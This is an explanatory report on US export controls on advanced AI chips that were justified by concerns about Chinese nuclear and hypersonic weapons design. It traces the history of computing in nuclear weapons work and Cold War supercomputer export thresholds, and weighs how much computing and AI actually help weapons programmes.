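# AI in the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the export controls based on that concern

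## What is the concern, and who has stated it?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China. US officials have justified this partly by saying that such chips help China design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. A hypersonic weapon is a missile or glide vehicle that flies above five times the speed of sound and manoeuvres within the atmosphere. The restriction is an export control, a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls.

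The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote, in the rule that began the restrictions, that China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", and it named nuclear weapons, hypersonics and other advanced missile systems. BIS wrote that China also used these machines to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to track its own citizens with AI surveillance tools. Weapons design was one of several justifications for the rule, so a reader who finds it weak would still have to address the others.

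In the 2022 rule, BIS also restricted American help to Chinese chip factories, partly because faster chips can handle the "computational loads necessary to model nuclear explosions". It tightened the limits on 28 Chinese organisations too, some of which had developed supercomputers that BIS believed to have a role in "nuclear explosive activities". All 28 were already on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. BIS had made the nuclear allegation against four of them in 2015, so the concern is older than the chip rules. To list an organisation, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe" that it has engaged in harmful activity or poses a significant risk of doing so, a standard well short of proof.

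The calculations at issue are mostly simulations, which solve the equations of physics to predict how a weapon design will behave. Computers run them using floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Physicists usually work in double precision, which gives each number 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, because rounding errors can build up over a simulation's many small steps. AI can use much less precise numbers, mostly of 16 bits or fewer. A chip can therefore be excellent at AI and ordinary at physics, and how powerful it is depends on which arithmetic is counted. In 2022 BIS defined a supercomputer by its speed at the more precise kinds of arithmetic, requiring at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) in double precision, or 200 in 32-bit single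 precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. For individual chips, BIS chose limits with AI in mind.

The concern is about a few laboratories, but BIS restricts a whole class of chips. American law already had catch-all controls, which require a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows it will serve a weapons programme. BIS argued that such rules work badly for China. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, and an exporter often cannot tell where a product will end up. So BIS added a test based on the chip's performance, which does not depend on what the exporter knows. It put the chips on its control list under "regional stability" and announced that it would deny most licences for China by default. BIS can refuse a licence without showing that the shipment would reach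 a weapons laboratory.

The weapons argument was also part of a larger strategy. Three weeks before the rule, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2022), said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that computing was one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade, and described it as a driver of military modernisation. Kannan and Rizvi (2022) point out in *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls*, a legal explainer, that he also set a new goal. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That goal would justify much the same controls even if AI chips contributed nothing to warhead design. China called the rules an "abuse of trade measures".

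In its press release on the chip export rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security went further than in the rule itself, writing that China used these chips and capabilities to "produce" advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. But the two officials it quoted on the purpose of the chip controls, Alan Estevez and Thea Kendler, spoke of military modernisation, surveillance and keeping sensitive technology from China's armed forces, and did not mention nuclear weapons.

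### From calculations to AI models

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the controls a year later, in October 2023, it shifted its emphasis from computers to the AI models trained on them. It wrote that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons. It singled out foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, and wrote that using them can lead to "improved design and execution" of such weapons.

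In 2022 BIS alleged that China was improving its calculations, and in 2023 it added that AI models can improve designs. The 2023 claim is about a possibility and is harder to test. BIS did not explain in either passage how a foundation model would improve a warhead.

The words "use" and "execution" also extend the claim beyond design. In 2023, BIS listed precise guidance for hypersonic platforms among the military applications of AI that worried it, along with automatic target recognition and cyber attacks. Guidance concerns how a missile flies after it is built. The official case therefore makes two claims about hypersonic weapons, that fast computers help engineers design them and that AI helps steer them, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

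A commenter on the 2022 rule objected that, according to research, China's military systems rely mainly on older, less sophisticated chips made in China, which American controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but maintained that the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, do, and so do the supercomputers that help to design weapons. The reply is partly fair, because the cited research was about the chips in military systems, not those in the laboratories that design them. But BIS offered no evidence in its reply that the laboratories need the newest chips, which is the point in dispute.

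In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security made the claim again in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that required chip manufacturers to check more carefully whose designs they were producing. The rule repeated the 2023 sentence about foundation models almost word for word and added autonomous weapons. It also explained that building such models takes a great deal of processing power, and therefore advanced chips. The argument now linked chips to models and models to weapons, but the rule controlled only the chips.

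BIS tied this to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress told it to control items that could contribute to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to new states or groups, while vertical proliferation is the growth and improvement of existing arsenals. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so the concern about China is vertical. In the 2022 rule, BIS supported this concern with a 2021 American intelligence assessment, which forecast that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. But a state can double its stockpile by making more copies of a warhead that already works, so the forecast provides a good deal of evidence about China's intentions but very little about whether better chips lead to better designs.

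### A second worry, about newcomers

Alongside the chip rules, the White House developed a separate concern that people who do not know how to make a weapon could ask an AI model for help. The clearest statement of this concern is in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined a category of powerful models partly by the danger of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could fall into the category even if its developer had added safeguards against such use.

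This concern depends on uplift, which is how much further someone gets towards a weapon with an AI system than with the tools and sources they already have. A model that only repeats information found in any university library gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

A year later, Biden ordered government tests to find out how much help models offer. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assigned the Commerce Department to lead voluntary, unclassified tests for risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It assigned nuclear and radiological risk to the Energy Department, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads. The NNSA's tests were to draw on classified material where needed, and to cover models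 both as released and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more dangerous. Dividing the work this way makes sense because much of the knowledge about warheads is secret, and a tester without access to it cannot judge whether a model has got something right.

Officials have not always mentioned nuclear weapons when discussing AI models. On 13 January 2025 the US government announced a rule on the worldwide spread of AI, which included controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could enable "the development of weapons of mass destruction". On the same day the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) described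 the danger as chemical or biological weapons and left out nuclear weapons. It reasoned that AI gives ordinary people tools that once required specialised skill, a concern about amateurs that has little to do with a Chinese weapons laboratory. Because "weapons of mass destruction" covers all of these weapons, an official's use of the phrase without saying which is meant is weak evidence of a specifically nuclear concern.

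President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a week after the fact sheet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 order widens voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models and includes cybersecurity provisions, but does not establish formal licensing.

### Three routes and two beneficiaries

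Put side by side, the official statements describe three quite different ways in which computing might help to make a weapon.

One use of advanced chips is simulation. The chips solve the equations of physics faster or in finer detail than older chips could, and experts read the results. This needs no AI, and it is the most natural reading of "calculations" in the 2022 export controls.

Another is design search, in which engineers use AI to work through possible designs. The usual tool is a surrogate model, a machine-learning model trained on simulation or test results to predict new ones quickly and approximately. Engineers run a slow simulation on a limited number of designs, train the surrogate on the results, use it to screen far more designs, and then run the slow simulation again on the few that look promising. This saves time, but the surrogate learns only from the data its owners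 give it and is unreliable for designs unlike any in that data.

The remaining route is asking a chat model for advice. The user needs hardly any computing power because someone else has already trained the model. BIS wrote in 2023 and 2025 that foundation models can improve weapons design, but it did not specify whether it meant advice or design search.

Who gains from AI depends on what each party already has. A newcomer, whether a group or a state without nuclear weapons, lacks experienced designers, test data and, most importantly, fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. The table gives a first estimate of where each route should matter for nuclear weapons. The estimate is based on what each party starts with, and the evidence may show that parts of it are wrong.

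| Route | State that already has the weapon | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: chips solve the physics | Matters most here: it has tested designs to check its programs against | Matters less: results are hard to trust without test data |
| Design search: AI speeds up or sorts through designs | Could matter: it has simulation and test results to train on | Matters little: it has few results to train on |
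| Advice: a chat model answers a person's questions | Matters less: its own experts know more, though a model may save them time | Matters most here: it lacks the experts |

The division is less sharp for hypersonic missiles, because a country that has never fielded one may still have its own engineers and test data from decades of work on ordinary missiles.

Export controls also affect these routes differently. Limits on chip sales directly affect simulation and design search, because weapons designers need the hardware for both. They affect advice only indirectly, by influencing who can train a capable model. Once the model is trained, a person seeking help needs an internet connection or a downloaded copy. Evidence about one route also reveals little about the others. For example, proof that a Chinese laboratory had simulated warheads on American processors would not show whether a chat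 model could help an amateur.

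## How much of making a nuclear weapon is a computing problem?

Better computers could help warhead designers a great deal without much affecting whether, or how soon, a country gets the bomb, depending on how much of the work is calculation. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis listed nine things a country needs besides the will. One is computing power. The others are enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and somewhere to build and test the device.

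A nuclear weapons programme has roughly five parts: obtaining fissile material, designing a weapon around it, making the non-nuclear components (mainly conventional explosives and electronics), perhaps testing the result, and fitting it to an aircraft or missile. These parts overlap, and designers can work for years while they wait for material. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress until 1995, described the difficulties in its 1993 report *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The table follows that report, except for the entries on how visible design and component work would be, which are inferred from what the work involves.

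| Stage | Cost and difficulty | Chance that outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Highest cost: about $200 million (1993 prices) for enough for one bomb a year, made openly; 10 to 50 times more for a larger, secret programme | High: the plants give off many signs, though Western intelligence missed much of Iraq's programme |
| Design | Takes time and money, but a determined state can reconstruct much of the secret information | Low: it needs offices, computers and a few experts |
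| Non-nuclear components | Demanding, but much of the equipment has civilian uses and is widely available | Moderate: some purchases attract attention |
| Testing | Not essential for a workable first weapon | High for an explosion of a kiloton or more |
| Delivery | A small aircraft or a basic missile could probably carry a first weapon; a reliable, long-lived missile warhead takes much more work | Low if the state has only a few weapons |

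OTA called fissile material the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries, in cost, resources and risk of discovery. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the form that weapons need, and separating it takes large, specialised plants because it is chemically almost identical to the rest. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must open such plants to international inspectors, so a hidden one is close to proof of a weapons programme. Iraq spent many billions of dollars on several ways of enriching uranium, but had not made enough for one bomb when it lost the 1991 Gulf War.

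Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the American wartime programme's spending to the end of 1945 at $1,188 million for Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, $390 million for Hanford, which made plutonium, and $74 million for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs. That is about $21 on making fissile material for every dollar on the laboratory, and calculation was only part of the laboratory's work. The ratio would probably be lower for a later programme, because the United States built three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge at once, without knowing which would work best.

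Better calculation can produce a design that gets more out of a given amount of fissile material, but it can't produce the material itself. For a state or group that bought or stole fissile material, the main problem would be turning it into a weapon, so design and construction would matter much more. In 1993, soon after the Soviet Union broke up, OTA worried about this possibility, though it found no reliable evidence that anyone had smuggled out militarily significant amounts.

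### The computers behind existing weapons

Weapons scientists have relied on calculation from the beginning. At Berkeley in 1942, two young physicists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, estimated how much fissile material a bomb would need, with help from a small group using mechanical desk calculators. Their estimates informed the government's decision to go ahead, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), a history of wartime computing at Los Alamos. Fissile material was so scarce at the time that physicists could do few experiments with it and had to calculate instead.

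The first "computers" at Los Alamos were people. The group began with about a dozen volunteers, many of them wives of the scientific staff, and grew to 25. A supervisor broke each problem into small steps so that several people could work on it at once. By late 1943 they were struggling to keep up, and the laboratory ordered IBM punched-card machines, which businesses used for accounting. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) dates their delivery to 4 April 1944. Operators rewired a board by hand to change the calculation and carried the cards from one machine to the next. The physicist Richard Feynman arranged a race between the machines and the human computers, who kept pace for about two days before tiring.

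The work was slow even by the standards of the time. Archer says the first simulation was finished in May 1944, within two months of the machines' arrival, while Lewis says it took three months. In early 1945 the team was completing less than one simulation a month. Feynman then got permission to tell the operators what the numbers were for, and they found a way to run up to three problems at a time, using cards of different colours. They finished 12 problems between April and July, when the first test took place.

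Lewis argues that this computing was essential to the test's success, which is convincing for a design that nobody had tried before. But the amount of computing was tiny. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, adds that the physicists did not entirely trust the machines' results and ran experiments alongside them. He writes that the first Soviet and Chinese bombs were also designed without digital computers. OTA concluded in 1993 that a state does not need a supercomputer to design a first-generation fission weapon, and that strict limits on supercomputer exports would matter very little compared with limits on the technology for making fissile material.

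More advanced weapons used much more computing. The physics of the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off a larger fusion one, was far more complicated. The American laboratories then wanted lighter, smaller and safer weapons, and each goal required more exact prediction. Los Alamos and its rival at Livermore, California, became leading buyers of the fastest computers. By the late 1980s, according to MacKenzie, designing one weapon took about 1,000 hours of processor time on a Cray supercomputer at Los Alamos, and considerably more at Livermore.

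Those machines were slow by present standards. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the warheads in its stockpile today are designs from before then or modifications of them. In mid-1993 the fastest computer in the world, at Los Alamos, ran about 60 billion double-precision operations a second. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can run about 34 trillion, roughly 570 times as many. However, the 60 billion was a measured speed, while the 34 trillion is a theoretical maximum. The ratio between the two machines' theoretical maximums is about 260.

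MacKenzie puts a supercomputer of the late 1980s at around a billion operations a second, so the 1,000 hours for a whole design come to about 3.6 million billion operations. An H100 at full speed would do them in under two minutes. Real physics programs run well below a chip's maximum speed, but even at a tenth of it the job would take less than 20 minutes. Ordinary server processors now run at trillions of operations a second too, so a limit on the newest AI chips would not stop a laboratory that only wanted to repeat the calculations behind the existing American warheads.

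Faster computers still help weapons designers. The programs of the 1980s simplified the physics, and their users relied on nuclear tests to catch the errors. Many of the programs were also two-dimensional, so they could not represent some irregularities that a three-dimensional simulation can. Doubling the detail in each of three dimensions multiplies the number of points to be calculated by eight, so weapons laboratories can use almost any amount of computing power.

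It is less clear whether the extra computing power produced much better weapons. Laboratory staff told MacKenzie that the weapons of the 1970s improved on those of the 1960s by a factor of about two, that the next decade brought less improvement, and that by the late 1980s even a 10 per cent gain was hard to find. Over the same period, supercomputers went from millions of operations a second to about a billion. The estimates of weapon improvement are insiders' impressions, and part of the slowdown may have come from the fall in testing, from about 40 American tests a year in the 1960s to 20 or fewer after 1971. Still, the gains shrank while computers became roughly a thousand times faster, which suggests that computing was not the main constraint on designers.

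### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to learn how hard it would be for an outsider to design a nuclear weapon. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts had begun to call the next country to get the bomb the "Nth country". Livermore hired three young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and, from 1965, Robert Selden, and asked them to design a bomb using only public sources. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), they had little or no experience with nuclear physics.

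Most of what outsiders know about how the experiment ran comes from declassified government records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group. The physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers for unclassified work. They had to avoid secret information, and they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody would reveal anything through a facial expression. They chose the more difficult of the two basic types of fission bomb, partly because they found it more interesting. Two Livermore critics remarked that a real government might care more about getting a quick result.

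The physicists had a final design after about three person-years of work, spread over three calendar years. Livermore gave it a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, but they did not learn the result until they had briefed officials around the country and given their last presentation at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran designer who had edited their report, then told them, as Dobson remembered it, that the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb. The device was too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a truck could have carried it.

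The experiment is good evidence that a small, able team with 1960s computers could produce a credible design on paper, so faster computers would save little time in designing a first weapon. But nobody built the device, and the Energy Department still withholds most of the report, including the main conclusions, so outsiders cannot check the laboratory's account of the result. Frank, asked whether any three physicists could have done it, suggested not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

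They also assumed that their imaginary country had plutonium and the factories to build the weapon. An appendix to the report listed plutonium as the major expense, estimating $60 million for the reactor and processing plants and about $10 million a year to run them, with several hundred staff. The physicists were confident that their fission design would work without a test, but wrote that they could see no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, without testing. This matters for established nuclear states, whose modern weapons are mostly thermonuclear.

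### Tacit knowledge

A sceptic could argue that a design on paper is the easy part. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a weapons programme depends on know-how that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone could explain, and which nobody learns from a list of instructions. If nuclear weapons depend on such knowledge, and the people who have it die without training successors, the world could in a sense "uninvent" the weapons, because a later generation would have to work out much of that knowledge again.

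The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the work of building a bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of its hardest problems were in engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at states that tried to copy a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to build its own version, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain could call on scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but took five years and ended up with a different design.

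The copying record is weaker evidence than it seems. Both countries also had to build an industry to make fissile material in those years, and nobody can separate out the time spent on design, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. Iraq supports their argument better, at least as far as computers are concerned. It had plenty of computing power, computer programs relevant to weapons and a thorough collection of the open literature, but in 1991 its designers still had no settled, practical design. Inspectors attributed much of the trouble to a shortage of skilled people.

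MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories, who described computer programs as necessary but insufficient. They said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, working beside experienced colleagues who knew which parts of a program to trust. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and had given up. Many designers of that period opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress experience, since the need for it is a good argument for continued testing. But laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend their programs.

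MacKenzie and Spinardi disagree with the Nth Country result less than it first appears. Dobson and his colleagues stopped at the point where the two sociologists would expect much of the trouble to begin. The designers the sociologists interviewed had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and a crude weapon tolerates more error. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, acknowledged that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and said that South Africa had done this to some extent.

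MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 argument suggests a limit on what a machine that has learned only from text can do. Such a system can find, combine and explain what people have written, but it has not learned the skills that nobody has managed to write down. How much this limits it depends on whether those skills can still be worked out. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that the boundary between written and unwritten skills moves, as engineers turn skills into procedures and manufacturers build them into equipment that anyone with money can buy. A chat model can also answer follow-up questions about what went wrong, which a textbook cannot do, and it may shorten the trial and error even if someone still has to go through it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that information alone is enough, but it gives no figure for how much this kind of expert help would be worth.

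The argument is weaker for a laboratory that already makes nuclear weapons. Its experienced staff can use a computer's output with some idea of where it is likely to be wrong. The laboratory's difficulty is preserving that experience after the tests that produced it have stopped.

### Simulation without tests

While the United States was still testing nuclear weapons, designers wrote or adapted computer programs to predict how a device would behave, and adjusted the programs when test measurements differed from the predictions. According to MacKenzie, the laboratories did not use a new program until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests, and designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it.

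After 1992 American designers could no longer carry out nuclear test explosions, but they still had to vouch for the weapons. In 1995 the government began "stockpile stewardship", a programme to maintain the existing arsenal indefinitely without such tests. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* describes how the laboratories got some of the most powerful supercomputers in the world to simulate tests, and kept permission for underground experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Computing therefore became more important to the United States when it stopped testing. The same reasoning applies to any nuclear state that gives up tests, including China, which announced a halt in 1996.

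Ageing makes the computing harder. Materials in a stored weapon change slowly and suppliers go out of business, so engineers have to replace parts with ones that are not quite the same. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons laboratories, wrote that even a new glue in an old weapon could alarm a design team. A simulation has to predict the effect of changes that no test covered, and the more a weapon differs from the tested version, the more the prediction depends on getting the underlying physics right.

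Scientists check such simulations against data from old tests, but the check is imperfect. Instruments could not go inside an exploding weapon where designers most wanted them, so the measurements often record the combined result of many processes. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several different models might all match the same test, and that some of them could be badly wrong in other circumstances. More computing power allows a finer simulation but cannot by itself show which model is right. For this reason, Gusterson wrote, laboratory scientists have gone back to records from the 1950s and 1960s and tried to understand them with present-day physics.

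According to the Institute for Advanced Study article, senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos said that confidence in the stockpile ultimately rests on their scientists' judgement. Few had direct experience even in 2005, when Linton Brooks, then head of the NNSA, said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from first concept to service would fit in one bus, and that most of them could retire the next day.

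The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China carried out 45, so China's designers have more questions they can answer only by simulation and fewer test results to check the answers against. Faster chips would help them with the simulations but would not give them more test results.

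## Have governments restricted computers for this reason before?

The United States has restricted computer exports since the early Cold War. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, exporters needed the Commerce Department's approval for nearly every computer sold to a communist country, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense Departments. Approval depended partly on politics. The Ford administration let an American company sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while Carter and Reagan cancelled several such sales over Soviet human rights policies and the invasion of Afghanistan.

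Personal computers made such broad control unworkable, because companies around the world sold millions of them through too many dealers for any government to track. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first of them for export. The fastest machines could still be controlled. Japan had become the main competitor to American makers, so in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control supercomputers together. They began with an unpublished list of about ten models, and manufacturers complained that the decisions seemed arbitrary.

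In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a limit on computing speed. The White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, said the main reason was that supercomputers could help other countries develop nuclear weapons and missiles. President George H. W. Bush later also cited codebreaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from a computer's hardware without running any program on it. A buyer considered risky could be refused a licence for a computer above the limit, and if it got one, it had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance and inspection of usage records.

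Safeguards on exported computers could backfire. India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the safeguards kept the country's other scientists from using it. Indian engineers built their own machines from commercially available chips, and in 1992 they introduced the first supercomputer developed in a third-world country.

The table shows the main steps up to 2006. The figures for 1984 and 1988 were in a slightly different unit that gives roughly the same numbers.

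| Year | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | About 100 | New machines joining the US–Japanese list |
| 1988 | 160 | First published US definition of a supercomputer, only a proposal |
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, under the new agreement with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military and weapons users; 7,000 for civilians | China, Russia and other countries in the third of four tiers |
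| 1999 | 6,500 for military and weapons users; 12,300 for civilians | The same tier |
| 2001 | 85,000 | The same tier |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same tier |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | The same tier |

American manufacturers pressed for the increases. In 1993, when President Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee asked him to lift the limit because her company's workstations now exceeded it. CoCom dissolved the next year. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide which licences to grant.

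The 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, and states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism could buy almost nothing. In the third tier, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which is hard in a country like China. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. Russia's nuclear weapons complex obtained 17 American computers illegally. Congress tightened the rules, and from February 1998 companies had to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. That July the Justice Department announced that an IBM subsidiary had pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and been fined $8.5 million.

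### When is a threshold worth holding?

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method for setting thresholds because the government tended to leave each one in place until manufacturers' complaints forced a review. They identified three conditions that had justified the controls during the Cold War: a task of great military importance needed a fast computer, a hostile country had the scientific and military means to pursue that task, and governments could keep the computers from that country. China and Russia plainly had the means to pursue nuclear work, so for them the argument depended on whether that work needed fast computers and whether governments could keep those computers from them.

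Goodman and colleagues looked for the fastest computer that a foreign buyer could get despite export controls. A Cray supercomputer was fairly easy to control because the maker sold only a few dozen and had to help install and run each one. A workstation with several processors was much harder to control. Companies sold thousands through dealers, often without knowing who the final buyer was, and the owner could make it faster by adding processors. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model could no longer be controlled about two years after its launch. They therefore estimated that in mid-1995 controls were pointless for computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected this threshold to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

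Goodman and colleagues asked engineers for the least powerful computer that would have done each job, because American laboratories generally buy the fastest they can afford. Lockheed, for example, designed its F-117 stealth aircraft on a mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computing staff estimated that a machine of 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. The minimum for a given task also tends to fall as programs improve. On a graph, they drew each task as a stalactite, with its tip at the minimum speed, above a rising line showing the speed of computers that anyone could get. Once the line passes the tip, no export threshold can prevent the task.

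Goodman and colleagues found that designing a first-generation nuclear weapon took less than 1,500 MTOPS, and that the wartime designers had managed without electronic computers. Trying to stop such programmes by restricting computers would be so futile that it would damage the credibility of export controls in general. More advanced weapons required at least 1,500 MTOPS and data from nuclear tests. Anyone could get 4,000 MTOPS, so the main obstacle was the test data, without which even the fastest computers of the day would probably not suffice. They thought the most powerful computers were necessary for the remaining nuclear task, which was to maintain confidence in existing weapons without testing.

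They wrote in one chapter that controls would slow the improvement of existing arsenals, and in another that nuclear work could no longer justify the controls. The two statements are consistent only if the second refers to basic weapons design, as most of the passage suggests. They estimated that a country with test data would need 10,000 to 15,000 MTOPS to simulate nuclear explosions. That was above the floor in 1995, but they forecast that the floor would overtake it within about five years. They found a stronger case for a threshold in radar and sonar processing aboard aircraft and ships, where a room full of linked workstations would not fit.

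The follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become difficult to find any task that strongly met all three conditions.

GAO disputed the evidence for the floor, writing that the 1995 study gave no empirical support for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable and never estimated what control would cost. Goodman and colleagues also did not assess how hostile countries might use fast computers, although the government had asked them to. The study's principal author replied that the government did not collect enough data. GAO then surveyed foreign suppliers and found that countries in China's tier could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from them without restrictions.

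GAO's survey examined whether a foreign manufacturer would sell China a comparable machine. That does not settle the matter, because Goodman and colleagues were more worried that American machines would reach China through dealers and second-hand buyers. The government's decision did not fit either analysis well. It set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, although the study it relied on found that machines below 4,000 could not be controlled, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the number.

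In a companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), GAO wrote that nuclear weapons were the only field in which the government had worked out how particular countries might use fast computers, and at what speeds. The Energy Department finished that work in June 1998, two and a half years after the rules were loosened. It concluded that such computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing. Russia, which had tested much more, would gain less, and personal computers would be enough for a new nuclear state.

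### The Cox report

In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, made the best-known version of the opposing case. The committee was investigating whether China had obtained American missile, computer and nuclear technology. Its five Republicans and four Democrats adopted its report unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service, and released a public version that May.

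The committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. It counted up to 603 American machines above 2,000 MTOPS that China might have received since 1996. It also argued that if China kept to the test ban, it would need such computers more than any other country, because it had few past tests to draw on. It thought machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might help China use stolen American warhead designs without further testing.

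The committee heavily qualified these claims. It acknowledged that fast computers were not necessary for designing warheads, that little was known about how China used the ones it had, and that the value of the 2,000 to 10,000 range was unclear. It put the requirement for the most demanding work, replacing tests with three-dimensional simulation, at a million MTOPS or more. The fastest American computers exported to China by then ran at about 10,000. About 77 per cent of the exported machines were below 4,000 MTOPS, a level that Goodman and colleagues had in 1995 considered impossible to control.

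The committee's findings on verification were better supported. American officials had been able to inspect only one high-performance computer in China. A 1998 agreement allowed them to request more visits, but China could refuse, and a visit could confirm only a computer's location, not how it was being used. The lack of inspections made diversion possible but was not evidence that it had happened.

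In *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University assessment, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) replied to the committee that American designers had not needed advanced computers for either of the two warheads whose secrets were most at issue. One of them, the W-88, was about thirty years old. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky added that its designers had used much weaker computers than those by then on open sale.

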